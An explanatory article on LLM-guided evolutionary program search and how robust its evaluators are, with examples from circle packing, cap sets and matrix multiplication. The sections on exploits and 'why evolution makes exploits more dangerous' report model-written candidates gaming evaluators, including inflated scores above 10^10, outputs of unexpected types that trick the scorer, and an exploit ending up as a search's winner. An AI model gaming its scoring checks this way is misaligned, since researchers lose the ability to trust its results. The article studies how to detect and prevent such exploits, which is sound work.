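# Evaluator robustness in LLM-guided evolutionary program search

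## How language models and evaluators search for programs

LLM-guided evolutionary program search uses a large language model (LLM) to find computer programs, and mathematical objects that programs can build. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and separate code scores the result. The highest-scoring programs go back to the model as material for the next attempt. Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which made the method widely known, in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Several groups have since released open-source systems that use the same method.

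Genetic programming is decades older than language models. A computer keeps a population of programs, makes small changes to them or combines parts of two, and retains the ones that perform best. People had to write the rules for these changes by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in the *AlphaEvolve* white paper that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. In newer systems, a language model makes the changes instead, drawing on what it learned from human-written code.

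Language models also produce plausible code that is wrong. The search can tolerate these errors because the model doesn't decide which programs to keep. A program that the model writes or edits for scoring is a *candidate program*. The fixed code that runs a candidate and returns its score is the *evaluator*, which some authors call the verifier. The search keeps or drops candidates based on that score, and evaluator robustness concerns how far the score can be trusted.

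### A small example: packing circles

One test problem appears in nearly all the work on these systems. The task is to place 26 circles, of any sizes, inside a square with sides of length 1, so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum stood at 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. In its simplest form the evaluator needs only a few lines:

```
evaluate(candidate):
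    centers, radii = run(candidate)      # stop it if it exceeds the time limit
    if there are not exactly 26 centers and 26 radii: return INVALID
    for each circle i, with center (x, y) and radius r:
        if r < 0: return INVALID
        if x - r < 0 or x + r > 1: return INVALID
        if y - r < 0 or y + r > 1: return INVALID
    for each pair of circles i, j:
        if distance(center i, center j) < radius i + radius j: return INVALID
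    return sum(radii)
```

This code contains no knowledge of how to pack circles well. It makes 104 comparisons with the sides of the square and 325 between pairs of circles, then adds up 26 numbers. *EvoAlloc* (2026), a paper on dividing computing effort among candidates, uses the same kind of evaluator, deterministic code that checks the boundary and overlaps and returns the objective without a language model. Working versions often add a tolerance, a small violation that the check ignores because computers round numbers.

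The method depends on packings being hard to find but easy to check. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), the *Nature* paper on FunSearch, gives a fast evaluator as the first condition for its approach and a graded score as the second. The sum of radii meets the second condition because a slightly better packing gets a slightly higher score, so the search can improve in small steps. A score that only marks answers right or wrong can't guide the search this way, which is why the paper places writing mathematical proofs outside the method's scope.

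### One turn of the loop

Before the search starts, the user writes a complete but possibly crude program and marks the part that the model may change. In AlphaEvolve, a comment line at each end marks this block. Everything outside the block stays as the user wrote it, including the evaluator. In the packing example, the block is a function that returns 26 centers and 26 radii, and the first version might arrange the circles in rings. The markers don't limit what the edited code does when it runs.

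Each turn begins with the choice of a parent from a database of earlier candidates. High scores improve a program's chances, but weaker programs keep some chance too, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, sort the programs by score and make the probability of selection inversely proportional to rank when the aim is to refine good programs:

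P(program of rank r) = (1/r) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

With three programs in the database, the best has a 6/11 probability of being drawn, the second 3/11 and the third 2/11. The system usually draws a few more programs as "inspirations", from which the model can borrow ideas.

Next the system builds the prompt. In AlphaEvolve, the prompt contains the parent program and its scores, some earlier programs and their scores, instructions for formatting a change, and any background the user has provided. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes one part of that background, a statement of the problem in ordinary language. This statement describes the intended goal (what the people running the search want, as distinct from what the score measures). The model receives the statement as advice, while the evaluator runs only the checks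 that somebody has coded.

The model then answers with an edit, normally as pairs of passages. The first passage in each pair is the exact text to find in the parent, and the second is its replacement. The model can replace the whole marked block, and often does, although the format suggests small repairs. Assumpção and colleagues measured the edits of one open-weight model on three problems and found that 86 to 94 percent of them spanned more than four fifths of the parent.

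The system applies the edit and passes the new candidate to the evaluator, which runs it under time and memory limits. Many candidates fail at this point. On a 32-circle version of the packing problem, about two thirds of the candidates that CodeEvolve produced by refining strong programs ran successfully, compared with under a third of those it produced by trying new directions under prompts that a model had rewritten. FunSearch discards failed candidates, while CodeEvolve gives them a score of zero and keeps their error logs, which later prompts can include.

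Last, the system stores the candidate and its score. Most databases divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so that one successful family cannot take over the whole population at once. FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve combine islands with MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as running time and keeps the best one in each group.

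The search loop is complete when a stored program becomes a parent. The program's score, whether right or wrong, affects the search in two ways. A high score makes the program more likely to be selected, and it marks the program in the model's prompt as an example of success.

### FunSearch

FunSearch let the model write very little. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero, digit by digit, modulo 3. Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each n, but they know its exact size only up to n = 6.

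Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed skeleton for this problem that goes through all the lists in order of priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, which began as one line returning zero for every list. A separate evaluation function then checked whether the finished collection was a cap set and returned its size, or nothing if the check failed. For n = 8, the search found a cap set of 512 lists, compared with the previous record of 496.

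The skeleton rejects any list that would break the rule, so a poor priority function can produce a small cap set but never an invalid one. Circle packing, as later systems set it up, lacks this protection. The candidate returns the coordinates itself, so only the evaluator can keep an overlapping arrangement out of the database.

The prompts, like the programs, were short. Each showed the model two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, followed by the empty header of the next version. The group chose a fast model over a better one and drew on the order of a million samples for its results, so each evaluation had to be quick. It typically used 15 machines or processes to generate functions and 150 evaluators running on ordinary processors.

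### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve relaxed most of these restrictions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, who applied the system to 67 mathematical problems, reproduce a comparison from the white paper. In substance it runs as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, at most 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
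| Language | Python | Any |
| Time per evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of model | Small; no gain from larger ones | Gains from the strongest available |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Metrics | One | Several at once |

A stronger model with a fuller prompt wastes fewer attempts, so the user can devote more compute to testing each candidate program. Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, which makes the method usable for problems where scoring requires training a neural network or timing code on real hardware. To save compute, a user can also arrange the tests in an evaluation cascade, where a candidate must pass quick tests before it reaches the more demanding ones. The white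 paper's experiments used two Gemini models together, a fast one to generate many ideas and a slower, more capable one to make occasional better suggestions.

In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator returns a set of named numbers, which for a packing problem might be the sum of radii and the running time. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising several metrics often improves the result even when the user cares about only one of them. They suggest that programs that score well on different metrics tend to differ in structure, which gives the model more varied examples.

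The white paper's results range from pure mathematics to Google's data centers. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

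In FunSearch's work on cap sets, the evolved program helps build the mathematical object directly. Georgiev and colleagues instead mostly used AlphaEvolve in *search mode*, in which the evolved program is itself a search procedure. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and the program's score is the score of that object. A new program can receive the best object found so far and try to improve it.

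Search mode saves time because a call to a language model takes far longer than checking a graph or a packing. A search that used one call per object would examine very few objects, but in search mode a single call produces a program that may examine millions. For example, an evolved packing program printed in *EvoAlloc* starts from several different layouts, runs up to 35,000 steps of simulated annealing (random adjustment that accepts changes for the worse less and less often) from each, refines the results by further numerical methods, and returns the best packing.

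In *generalizer mode*, the evolved program must give a good answer for every problem size, and the evaluator scores it on a sample of sizes. A circle-packing program, for example, would take any number n and return a packing of n circles. Georgiev and colleagues used the mode for Kakeya sets over finite fields, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They scored each candidate by the average normalised size of the sets it produced for many large primes or prime powers. They regard the mode as harder than search mode, though it produced some of their most exciting results.

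The two modes produce different things to check. Search mode produces one object, such as 26 centers and 26 radii, which anyone can verify without reading the program that found it. Georgiev and colleagues concede that the programs are often hard to interpret, but this matters little when only the object needs checking. Generalizer mode produces a program and an implied claim that it works for infinitely many sizes, of which the evaluator has tried a few. Evolved rules for practical use are similar to generalizer programs. FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, and such a rule has to work on items that nobody has seen yet.

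### The open reimplementations

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but others soon rebuilt the system from its description. *OpenEvolve* (2025) came out on 20 May 2025, six days after AlphaEvolve's announcement. It is the closest copy of the three systems described here, with the same four components: a prompt builder, a group of language models, a pool of evaluators and a program database. Its circle-packing run began with circles in rings and a sum of radii of about 1.87. A hexagonal arrangement raised the sum to 2.18, a grid to 2.32, and a program that called a standard numerical optimiser to 2.634. The user contributed to the last increase by changing the instructions for the second phase of the run to suggest optimisation techniques.

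*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) keeps AlphaEvolve's islands, block markers and edit format, but aims to need fewer candidates. It can favour parents that have had few offspring, screens out proposals too similar to existing programs before running them, and shifts its calls toward whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score within 150 program evaluations. CodeEvolve also keeps the islands and the edit format, and evolves the prompts alongside the programs. It scored 2.63598 on the 26-circle packing problem, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

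Rankings among these systems are unstable. When Assumpção and colleagues ran all three open systems with the same small model and the same budget, ShinkaEvolve's best packing scored 2.616 and OpenEvolve's 2.625, both well below what their developers had reported. The choice of model probably explains part of the shortfall, and the prompt can matter too. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reprints ShinkaEvolve's default packing prompt, which states the best known result, recommends circles of varying size with larger ones toward the middle, and names suitable optimisation routines. The paper argues that such hints strongly affect how many samples a search needs.

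Recent searches execute far fewer programs than FunSearch's million. CodeEvolve evaluated 2,261 candidates over three runs of the 32-circle problem, and a little over 8,000 on each of two harder problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a simpler design, a single script that keeps one champion program, makes one model call per round and has no islands or program database. It still broke ten records on Packomania, a public list of best known packings, for $28. The system omits most of the evolutionary machinery but keeps an independent verifier, since a search needs some way to score its candidates.

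To set up a new problem in OpenEvolve, the user supplies an initial program with a marked block, an evaluation function that returns named metrics, and a configuration file. The other open systems require much the same. Customers of the commercial version of AlphaEvolve also build the controller and the evaluation loop themselves, as Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes. The amount of work depends on whether one includes later revisions to the specification. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months adjusting their specifications, because constraints they had not thought to write down became apparent only once the search began returning results.

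## What a robust evaluator is, and why a large search tests it

An evaluator is *robust* for a given search if the highest-scoring candidates the search can reach also serve the intended goal well. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well because of an error or gap in the evaluator rather than because it serves that goal. Many papers call this reward hacking.

The definition refers to a particular search because the same evaluator can be robust for one search and not for another. A longer run reaches more candidates, and a stronger language model reaches different ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared two models on the 26-circle packing problem. In its system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each candidate and a second agent reviews it for exploits. The reviewer flagged 7.8 percent of the candidates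 from GPT-5.2-codex in one configuration and 16.6 percent in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-codex-mini. The smaller model wrote only about 90 to 100 candidates per run, but at the larger model's rates the reviewer would have flagged about seven or more of them. The percentages are rough because each configuration was run only twice. Still, the task and scoring were the same for both models, and only the stronger model's search seems to have reached candidates that exploit the evaluator.

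Robustness differs from average accuracy, which is the share of all candidates that the evaluator judges correctly. Most candidates are mediocre and nobody will ever use them, so errors about them cost little. The errors that matter concern the few at the top. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, gives a formula that shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let α be the share of candidates that are good. Suppose the evaluator accepts every good candidate and accepts a bad one with probability ε. The share of bad candidates among those it accepts is then

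(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

If one candidate in 1,000 is good and ε is 1 percent, the evaluator judges 99 percent of candidates correctly, but 91 percent of those it accepts are bad. Searches for new records fall in this range because record-breaking candidates are rare. If the existing record is already the best possible, α is zero and every apparent improvement is false.

### Kinds of error

An evaluator makes a *false acceptance* when it gives a high score to a candidate that is invalid or worse than the score indicates, and a *false rejection* when it discards or underrates a good candidate. Ordinary software tests produce both errors. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, points out that unit tests are less comprehensive than a proof checker because they only check a program's results on chosen inputs.

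False rejections harm a large search much less than false acceptances do. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by the probability τ that it accepts a correct candidate and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the checker will accept at least one correct candidate in N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − τp)^N. If p is 1 in 1,000 and N is 10,000, a checker that wrongly rejects half of all correct candidates still has a 99.3 percent chance of accepting at least one. More attempts make up for false rejections, but they also produce more false acceptances.

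This holds only if the rejections are random. An evaluator that always rejects a certain kind of good candidate, for example because its time limit is too short, will keep the search from finding that kind, however many attempts it makes. Designers sometimes accept this loss to avoid false acceptances. Georgiev and colleagues looked for sets of points in the plane that contain no convex polygon with a given number of corners. Their evaluator returned a score of minus infinity whenever two points were very close together or three points were nearly in line, because rounding could produce wrong answers in those cases. This may have rejected some valid sets, but it excluded cases where false acceptances were likely.

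Two other things can raise a score without real progress. Random noise changes the score for reasons outside the program, such as other jobs slowing the machine while the evaluator times code. With overfitting, the score is correct for the tested cases, but the program suits those cases better than others. Rerunning the evaluator reveals noise because the score changes, and testing on new cases reveals overfitting because the program loses its advantage. An exploit can pass both checks if the evaluator's code has the same gap on every run and for every case. To find it, someone has to read the program or check its output with different code.

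The score alone does not distinguish these causes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes "meaningless progress" in AlphaEvolve runs, which includes programs that trick the evaluator and small gains from random chance. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry and logged detailed statistics for each run, which made it possible to detect when a perfect score came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

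### Why the highest score tends to contain a large error

Let S(x) be the score of candidate x, U(x) its true value by the intended goal, and e(x) the evaluator's error:

S(x) = U(x) + e(x)

A candidate can reach the top through a large U, a large e or a mixture of the two. Choosing the largest S therefore favours large positive errors, even if the errors average zero over all candidates. Suppose that the true values vary with standard deviation s and the errors with standard deviation σ, both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and they are independent. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the other candidates that comes from error is

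σ² / (s² + σ²)

Half of the lead is error if the true values and the errors vary equally, and nine tenths is error if the true values vary only a third as much as the errors. The second case is common late in a search, when the surviving programs are similar and differ little in quality.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this model to systems that repeatedly change themselves and keep any change that scores better. They note that the model matches the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. The bias grows when most changes are harmful. For example, a system might accept a change that truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise, because noise made it score as an improvement. In such cases, the measured change exceeds the true change by 1.53 standard deviations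 on average.

The size of the search sets how large the errors can become. For N candidates with independent Gaussian errors of mean zero and standard deviation σ, a short derivation gives an upper limit on the expected largest error. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials for all N errors. Taking averages and logarithms gives

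expected largest error ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

expected largest error ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The formula gives about 4.3σ for 10,000 candidates, a number typical of recent systems, and 5.4σ for 2,000,000, which is closer to the scale of FunSearch. These estimates are too high, especially when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang point out that the formula gives 1.67σ for four candidates, where the exact value is 1.03σ. At 10,000 the exact value is about 3.9σ. The winner's error is usually somewhat below the largest error, because the winner also needs a good true score.

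Hu and Tang measured the effect by letting Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. When the system chose among rewrites by their scores on 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out cases (test inputs kept out of the search) by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These figures include both noise and overfitting, because the system reused the same questions in every round.

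Gaussian noise is manageable because testing two hundred times as many candidates raises the limit by only about a quarter, and repeated measurement reduces σ. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that N independent checks of one fixed answer, decided by majority, can reduce the chance of error to at most e^(−N/18). By that formula, about 345 checks of each candidate would keep the chance of even one error among 2,000,000 candidates below 1 percent. The paper warns against confusing this with sampling many different answers, which is a search and gives no such protection. Repetition also fails when the checks share a fault, as when a deterministic evaluator returns the same wrong score every time.

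Exploits behave differently from noise. Suppose each candidate has a probability q of hitting one. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 in 100,000, a search of 10,000 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one exploit. A search of 2,000,000 candidates should find 20 on average, and its chance of finding none is about two in a billion. The evaluator judges 99.999 percent of candidates correctly in both searches. The same expression gives the chance of finding at least one good candidate, so a search large enough to find a good candidate that occurs once in 100,000 is also large enough to find an equally rare exploit.

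*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related effect when models repeatedly wrote code until it passed a set of unit tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where code that passed was more likely to contain hidden bugs. When the paper penalized each false acceptance, extra attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns, and with a high enough penalty the best number of attempts was zero.

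An exploit's error can also be far larger than any plausible noise. Valid packings of 26 circles reach a sum of about 2.636, but when Ishibashi and colleagues ran the stronger model without the reviewing agent, the highest recorded score exceeded 10^10. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In its weak form, pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and in its strong form it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm depends on how often extremely large errors occur. Error distributions with long tails, where such errors are more common, make the strong form more likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of their own environment, distinguishes regressional Goodhart, where score and goal correlate imperfectly, from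 extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leaves the range in which they correlate at all. Ordinary programs stay within that range, so testing an evaluator on them can give false confidence.

A limit on the largest error gives much better protection than a low average error. If every candidate the search can reach has a score within δ of its true value, the winner is at most 2δ worse than the best candidate the search produced. The winner's true value is at least its score minus δ. Its score is at least the best candidate's score, which is at least the best candidate's true value minus δ. The bound does not depend on N, so it holds for a search of any length.

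### Why evolution makes exploits more dangerous

In independent sampling, an exploit is one bad candidate that can be deleted without affecting the others. In evolutionary search, its high score makes it likely to become a parent and an example in later prompts.

Vesper's settings show how quickly an exploit could spread. Each island holds at most five programs, and the system draws 70 percent of parents from the top fifth by score, which in a full island is one program. If that program were an exploit, it would be the parent of about 70 percent of the island's new candidates. After every 50 candidates, the islands also copy their best programs to their neighbours. Ishibashi and colleagues added the reviewing agent to keep exploits out of the pool of parents.

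A child normally inherits most of its parent's code, including the part that causes the false score. The chance that a new program contains an exploit may have been 1 in 100,000 before the first one appeared, but it could easily be one half among the children of that first program. A child that loses the exploit will score far below its parent, so the search treats it as a worse program.

Children do not inherit lucky scores caused by random noise, because each child is measured afresh. But a lucky score can still distort the search by setting a standard that better programs may fail to reach, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

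Evolution can also reach exploits that independent sampling would almost never find. If a small violation raises the score a little and a larger one raises it more, the search can approach the exploit step by step, just as it approaches a better packing. In search mode, the evolved programs can themselves call the scoring function and optimise against it. If 10,000 programs each try a million objects, the function has to score ten billion objects correctly.

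Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked with Georgiev and colleagues, wrote in the 2025 blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in their verification code. These exploits included degenerate solutions and approximate solutions that the code scored too highly.

An exploit can make the search lose a good program as well as add a bad one. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for rules that decide which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. The evaluator did not check that the length of each program's list of entries to keep matched the memory budget, and the search produced two different exploits of unenforced output rules like this one. In one long run, a promising program appeared at iteration 1,073. The search later discarded it, and the final winner,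 from iteration 1,264, was an exploit. The researchers reported the earlier program instead. They acknowledged that one run could not show whether its success was repeatable or came from a lucky lineage.

### How an untrusted model can produce a trustworthy result

Anyone can check a claimed factor of a large number by doing one division, and it makes no difference who supplied the factor. The case for trusting the results of program search has the same form. It rests on four premises:

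1. The evaluator computes its score correctly.
2. The score captures the intended goal.
3. The candidate cannot influence the evaluator, except through the answer it submits.
4. Performance on the tested cases carries over to the cases that matter.

If all four premises hold, a candidate with a high score is good. None of the premises is about the language model, its training or how it arrived at the code, so the conclusion follows even if the model is unreliable or tries to deceive.

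The premises correspond to four parts of the error e(x). Let S₀ be the score that the evaluator would return for the same answer without interference from the candidate. Let T be the exact value of the scoring formula on the tested cases, and V its exact value on all the cases that matter. Then

e = (S − S₀) + (S₀ − T) + (T − V) + (V − U)

The four differences measure interference, miscalculation, failure to carry over to other cases, and the gap between the score and the goal. Each is zero if its matching premise holds. A large positive value in any one is enough to cause a false acceptance, even if the other three are zero.

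An evaluator that miscalculates can accept impossible results. In an early problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, candidates exploited errors in the scoring function's numerical integration to get scores that no function could actually achieve. The goal was clear and the formula was correct, but the computer's approximation of the formula was wrong.

An evaluator can calculate its score correctly and still fail if the formula omits part of the goal. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI for research on computer systems, includes a task where the aim is to spread the work of a model's "experts" (specialised sub-networks) evenly across processors. One candidate achieved an excellent balance, which the evaluator measured correctly, but the result was useless because the candidate had given 97 percent of the experts a weight of zero.

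If candidates can influence the evaluator, the score may not reflect the quality of the answer at all. Keeping the evaluator's source code fixed does not prevent this, because that code still processes the candidate's output. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mentions programs that returned an unexpected type of data to trick the evaluator into giving a high score.

An evaluator can judge every test case correctly and still accept a program that fails on other cases. Bérczi obtained a ranking function with no violations on a benchmark of 71 singularities (points where a geometric shape is not smooth), but then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on that function. Bérczi extended the benchmark to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples, and evolved a new function.

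If an evaluator is not robust, its results can still be correct, but they are only as reliable as the model that wrote the candidate programs. GPT-5.1-codex-mini produced no flagged exploits for circle packing, so its scores may well have been sound. Their soundness would then reflect the limits or habits of that model, and replacing it with a stronger one would remove this protection even if the evaluator stayed the same.

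Most of the premises are easier to satisfy for finite mathematical objects. In the circle-packing problem, the score is the sum users want to maximise, so it captures the goal almost by definition. The packing is the only case that matters, so the result doesn't have to generalise to others. To rule out interference, a researcher can save the 26 centres and radii as plain numbers, discard the program that produced them and check the numbers on another machine. The calculation still has to be correct, and different people can do it independently with different code.

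A program evolved in generalizer mode, or a rule meant for next month's data, lacks these advantages, and the program has to run during each test. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a strict standard for mathematics and theoretical computer science: a result from an AI-based method needs either a proof that a computer can confirm without human involvement or certification by a domain expert. A finite object with an exact check meets the first condition directly, while a general claim needs a separate proof.

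### Leaky evaluators as guides

A *leaky evaluator* is usually right but gives false acceptances that a search can reach, for example because it approximates. One could reasonably object that the search doesn't need a robust evaluator if a strict check follows. The leaky evaluator then only has to lead the search toward good candidates, because the strict check removes any false acceptances before anyone relies on them.

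One advantage of a leaky evaluator is speed, which lets the search try more candidates for the same money. For a problem about the sign changes of a function and its Fourier transform, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast, leaky verifier in floating-point arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one in rational arithmetic, which represents fractions exactly. Another problem required the largest or smallest absolute value of a polynomial over all points of a circle. The evaluator checked only a coarse set of points during the search, and they tested the resulting polynomials on finer sets afterward.

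A leaky evaluator can also give a smoother score. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A strict score would count the touching cylinders and reject any illegal arrangement, so a near miss would earn no credit. A score based on the distances between cylinders rewards each step toward contact, and it made the search faster and more successful. *Let the Barbarians In* also recommends smoother scores for computer systems research.

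In their work on kissing numbers, Georgiev and colleagues combined a smooth score to guide the search with a strict final check. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere. They fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by the total overlap between pairs, which let the search compare invalid arrangements and gradually reduce the overlap. Rounding usually prevented the total from reaching exactly zero, but once it was below about 10^−20, they could prove that a valid arrangement existed. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

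The strict step still has to be carried out, however. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere that reproduce the averages of certain polynomials, the same group accepted any configuration with an error below 10^−8. They call the results high-precision candidates and leave for future work the computer-assisted proof that exact solutions lie nearby.

A strict check also cannot recover good candidates that the search never produced. If exploits take over the population early, the search may use its whole budget refining them, and the final check will correctly reject everything. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit with an inflated score can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". Yet in their own runs without the reviewing agent, the best score after excluding those above 3 was 2.63599, the same as the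 best result with the reviewer. The islands may have kept some lineages free of exploits. Excluding scores above 3 worked only because the exploits' scores were implausibly high. An exploit that scored 2.64 would have passed as a new record. The memory-management search did worse, since it discarded its promising program and finished with an exploit.

Running the strict check on each new best candidate before it can become a parent avoids much of this waste. New bests are rare. If 10,000 candidates arrive in random order, a new best appears about 10 times on average, and among 2,000,000 it appears about 15 times. An evolving population produces new bests more often because its scores climb, but they remain a small share of all candidates. With 10 new bests in 10,000 candidates, a strict check that takes 100 times as long as the guide would add about 10 percent to the evaluation time. Checking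 only new bests would miss exploits that score just below the current best, and those can still become parents.

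## Exact checks on finite objects

The strictest evaluators test finite objects, such as a list of vectors or a table of coefficients. The evolved program writes out the object, and separate code tests it using only whole numbers or fractions, regardless of how the program found it. This arithmetic involves no rounding, so the code needs no tolerance and returns the same answer on every machine.

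### Cap sets and zero-one tables

FunSearch's cap sets are a simple case. A cap set is a set of vectors, each a list of n digits from 0 to 2, in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The condition applies only to distinct vectors because any vector added to itself three times gives zero modulo 3.

For n = 2 there are nine vectors. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) contains four triples, and a complete check adds up each one:

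```
(0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
(0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
(0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
(0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)
```

No sum is (0,0), so this is a cap set of size four. Adding (2,2) would break the cap set property, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused vectors would also create a zero sum.

The set that FunSearch found in dimension 8 has 512 of the 6,561 possible vectors and contains 22,238,720 triples. Checking pairs is faster than checking every triple. For any two distinct vectors x and y, the only third vector that brings the sum to zero is −(x + y), which always differs from both. The code therefore looks up this third vector for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirms that it is not in the set. By contrast, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space for n = 8 at around 3^1,600, a number with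 more than 760 digits.

A finite object can also support a claim about infinitely many cases if a theorem connects them. The same group searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. They found one with 792 vectors of 12 digits each. Every vector has seven non-zero digits, and no two vectors have them in the same set of positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. A computer can check all of these conditions. An existing theorem turns the set into a lower bound on the cap set capacity, which is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. This raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

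*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) combines an exact check with credit for near misses. The paper uses OpenEvolve to fill a table with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns intersect in nine ones. For a table with 11 rows and 21 columns, the check covers 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns.

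Each program returns two tables. The first scores −1 if it contains any violation. Otherwise, its score is the number of 1s it contains, doubled if that number equals the best so far and quadrupled if it is higher. The second table may contain violations and scores at most half a point, with more for fewer violations. Half a point can't outweigh a single extra 1 in a valid first table, so the second table can guide the search without letting an invalid table outrank a valid one.

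### Matrix multiplication

A recipe for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices A and B with R multiplications has a fixed form. It computes R products, each of which is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A times a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of those R products. Let u, v and w be the three sets of weights. The recipe is correct if

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k) = T(i, j, k)

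for all i, j and k from 1 to 16. Here T(i, j, k) is 1 if entry i of A times entry j of B belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. This makes 4,096 equations, of which 64 have a 1 on the right. If all of them hold, the recipe works for every pair of matrices, so a finite check settles a claim about infinitely many inputs.

AlphaEvolve's recipe has R = 48, so it has 2,304 weights. The evolved program finds these weights by gradient descent, which adjusts them gradually and tends to end at values like 0.4999997. Novikov and colleagues had the evaluator round every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring. Doubling all the weights then makes them whole numbers and changes the 1 on the right-hand side to 8, so a computer can test the equations without fractions. The 4 × 4 recipe uses complex numbers, and the same method works on their real and imaginary parts.

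The rounding matters because a small error in the equations proves very little. A simpler problem shows why. Suppose someone wants to write x²y as a weighted sum of two cubes. The expression

((x + εy)³ − x³) / (3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

comes as close to x²y as one likes when ε is small enough, yet no weighted sum of two cubes equals x²y exactly. Three are necessary. Some sizes of matrix multiplication have the same trap: an approximate recipe can have a tiny error and use fewer multiplications than any exact recipe.

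Novikov and colleagues used the prompt to ask for near-integer weights, and the search adapted to the exact check by evolving a program with a penalty that pulls the weights toward integers and half-integers. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known multiplication count in 38 cases, beat it in 14 and fell short in two.

Rounding can cause a correct recipe to be rejected if it needs weights such as 1/3 or √2. This might explain one of the two shortfalls, in which AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 9 matrix, against a record of 104. The title of the paper reporting the record describes that solution as possibly "irreducibly irrational". Memory limits could explain the shortfall equally well, since Novikov and colleagues report that larger sizes often ran out of memory.

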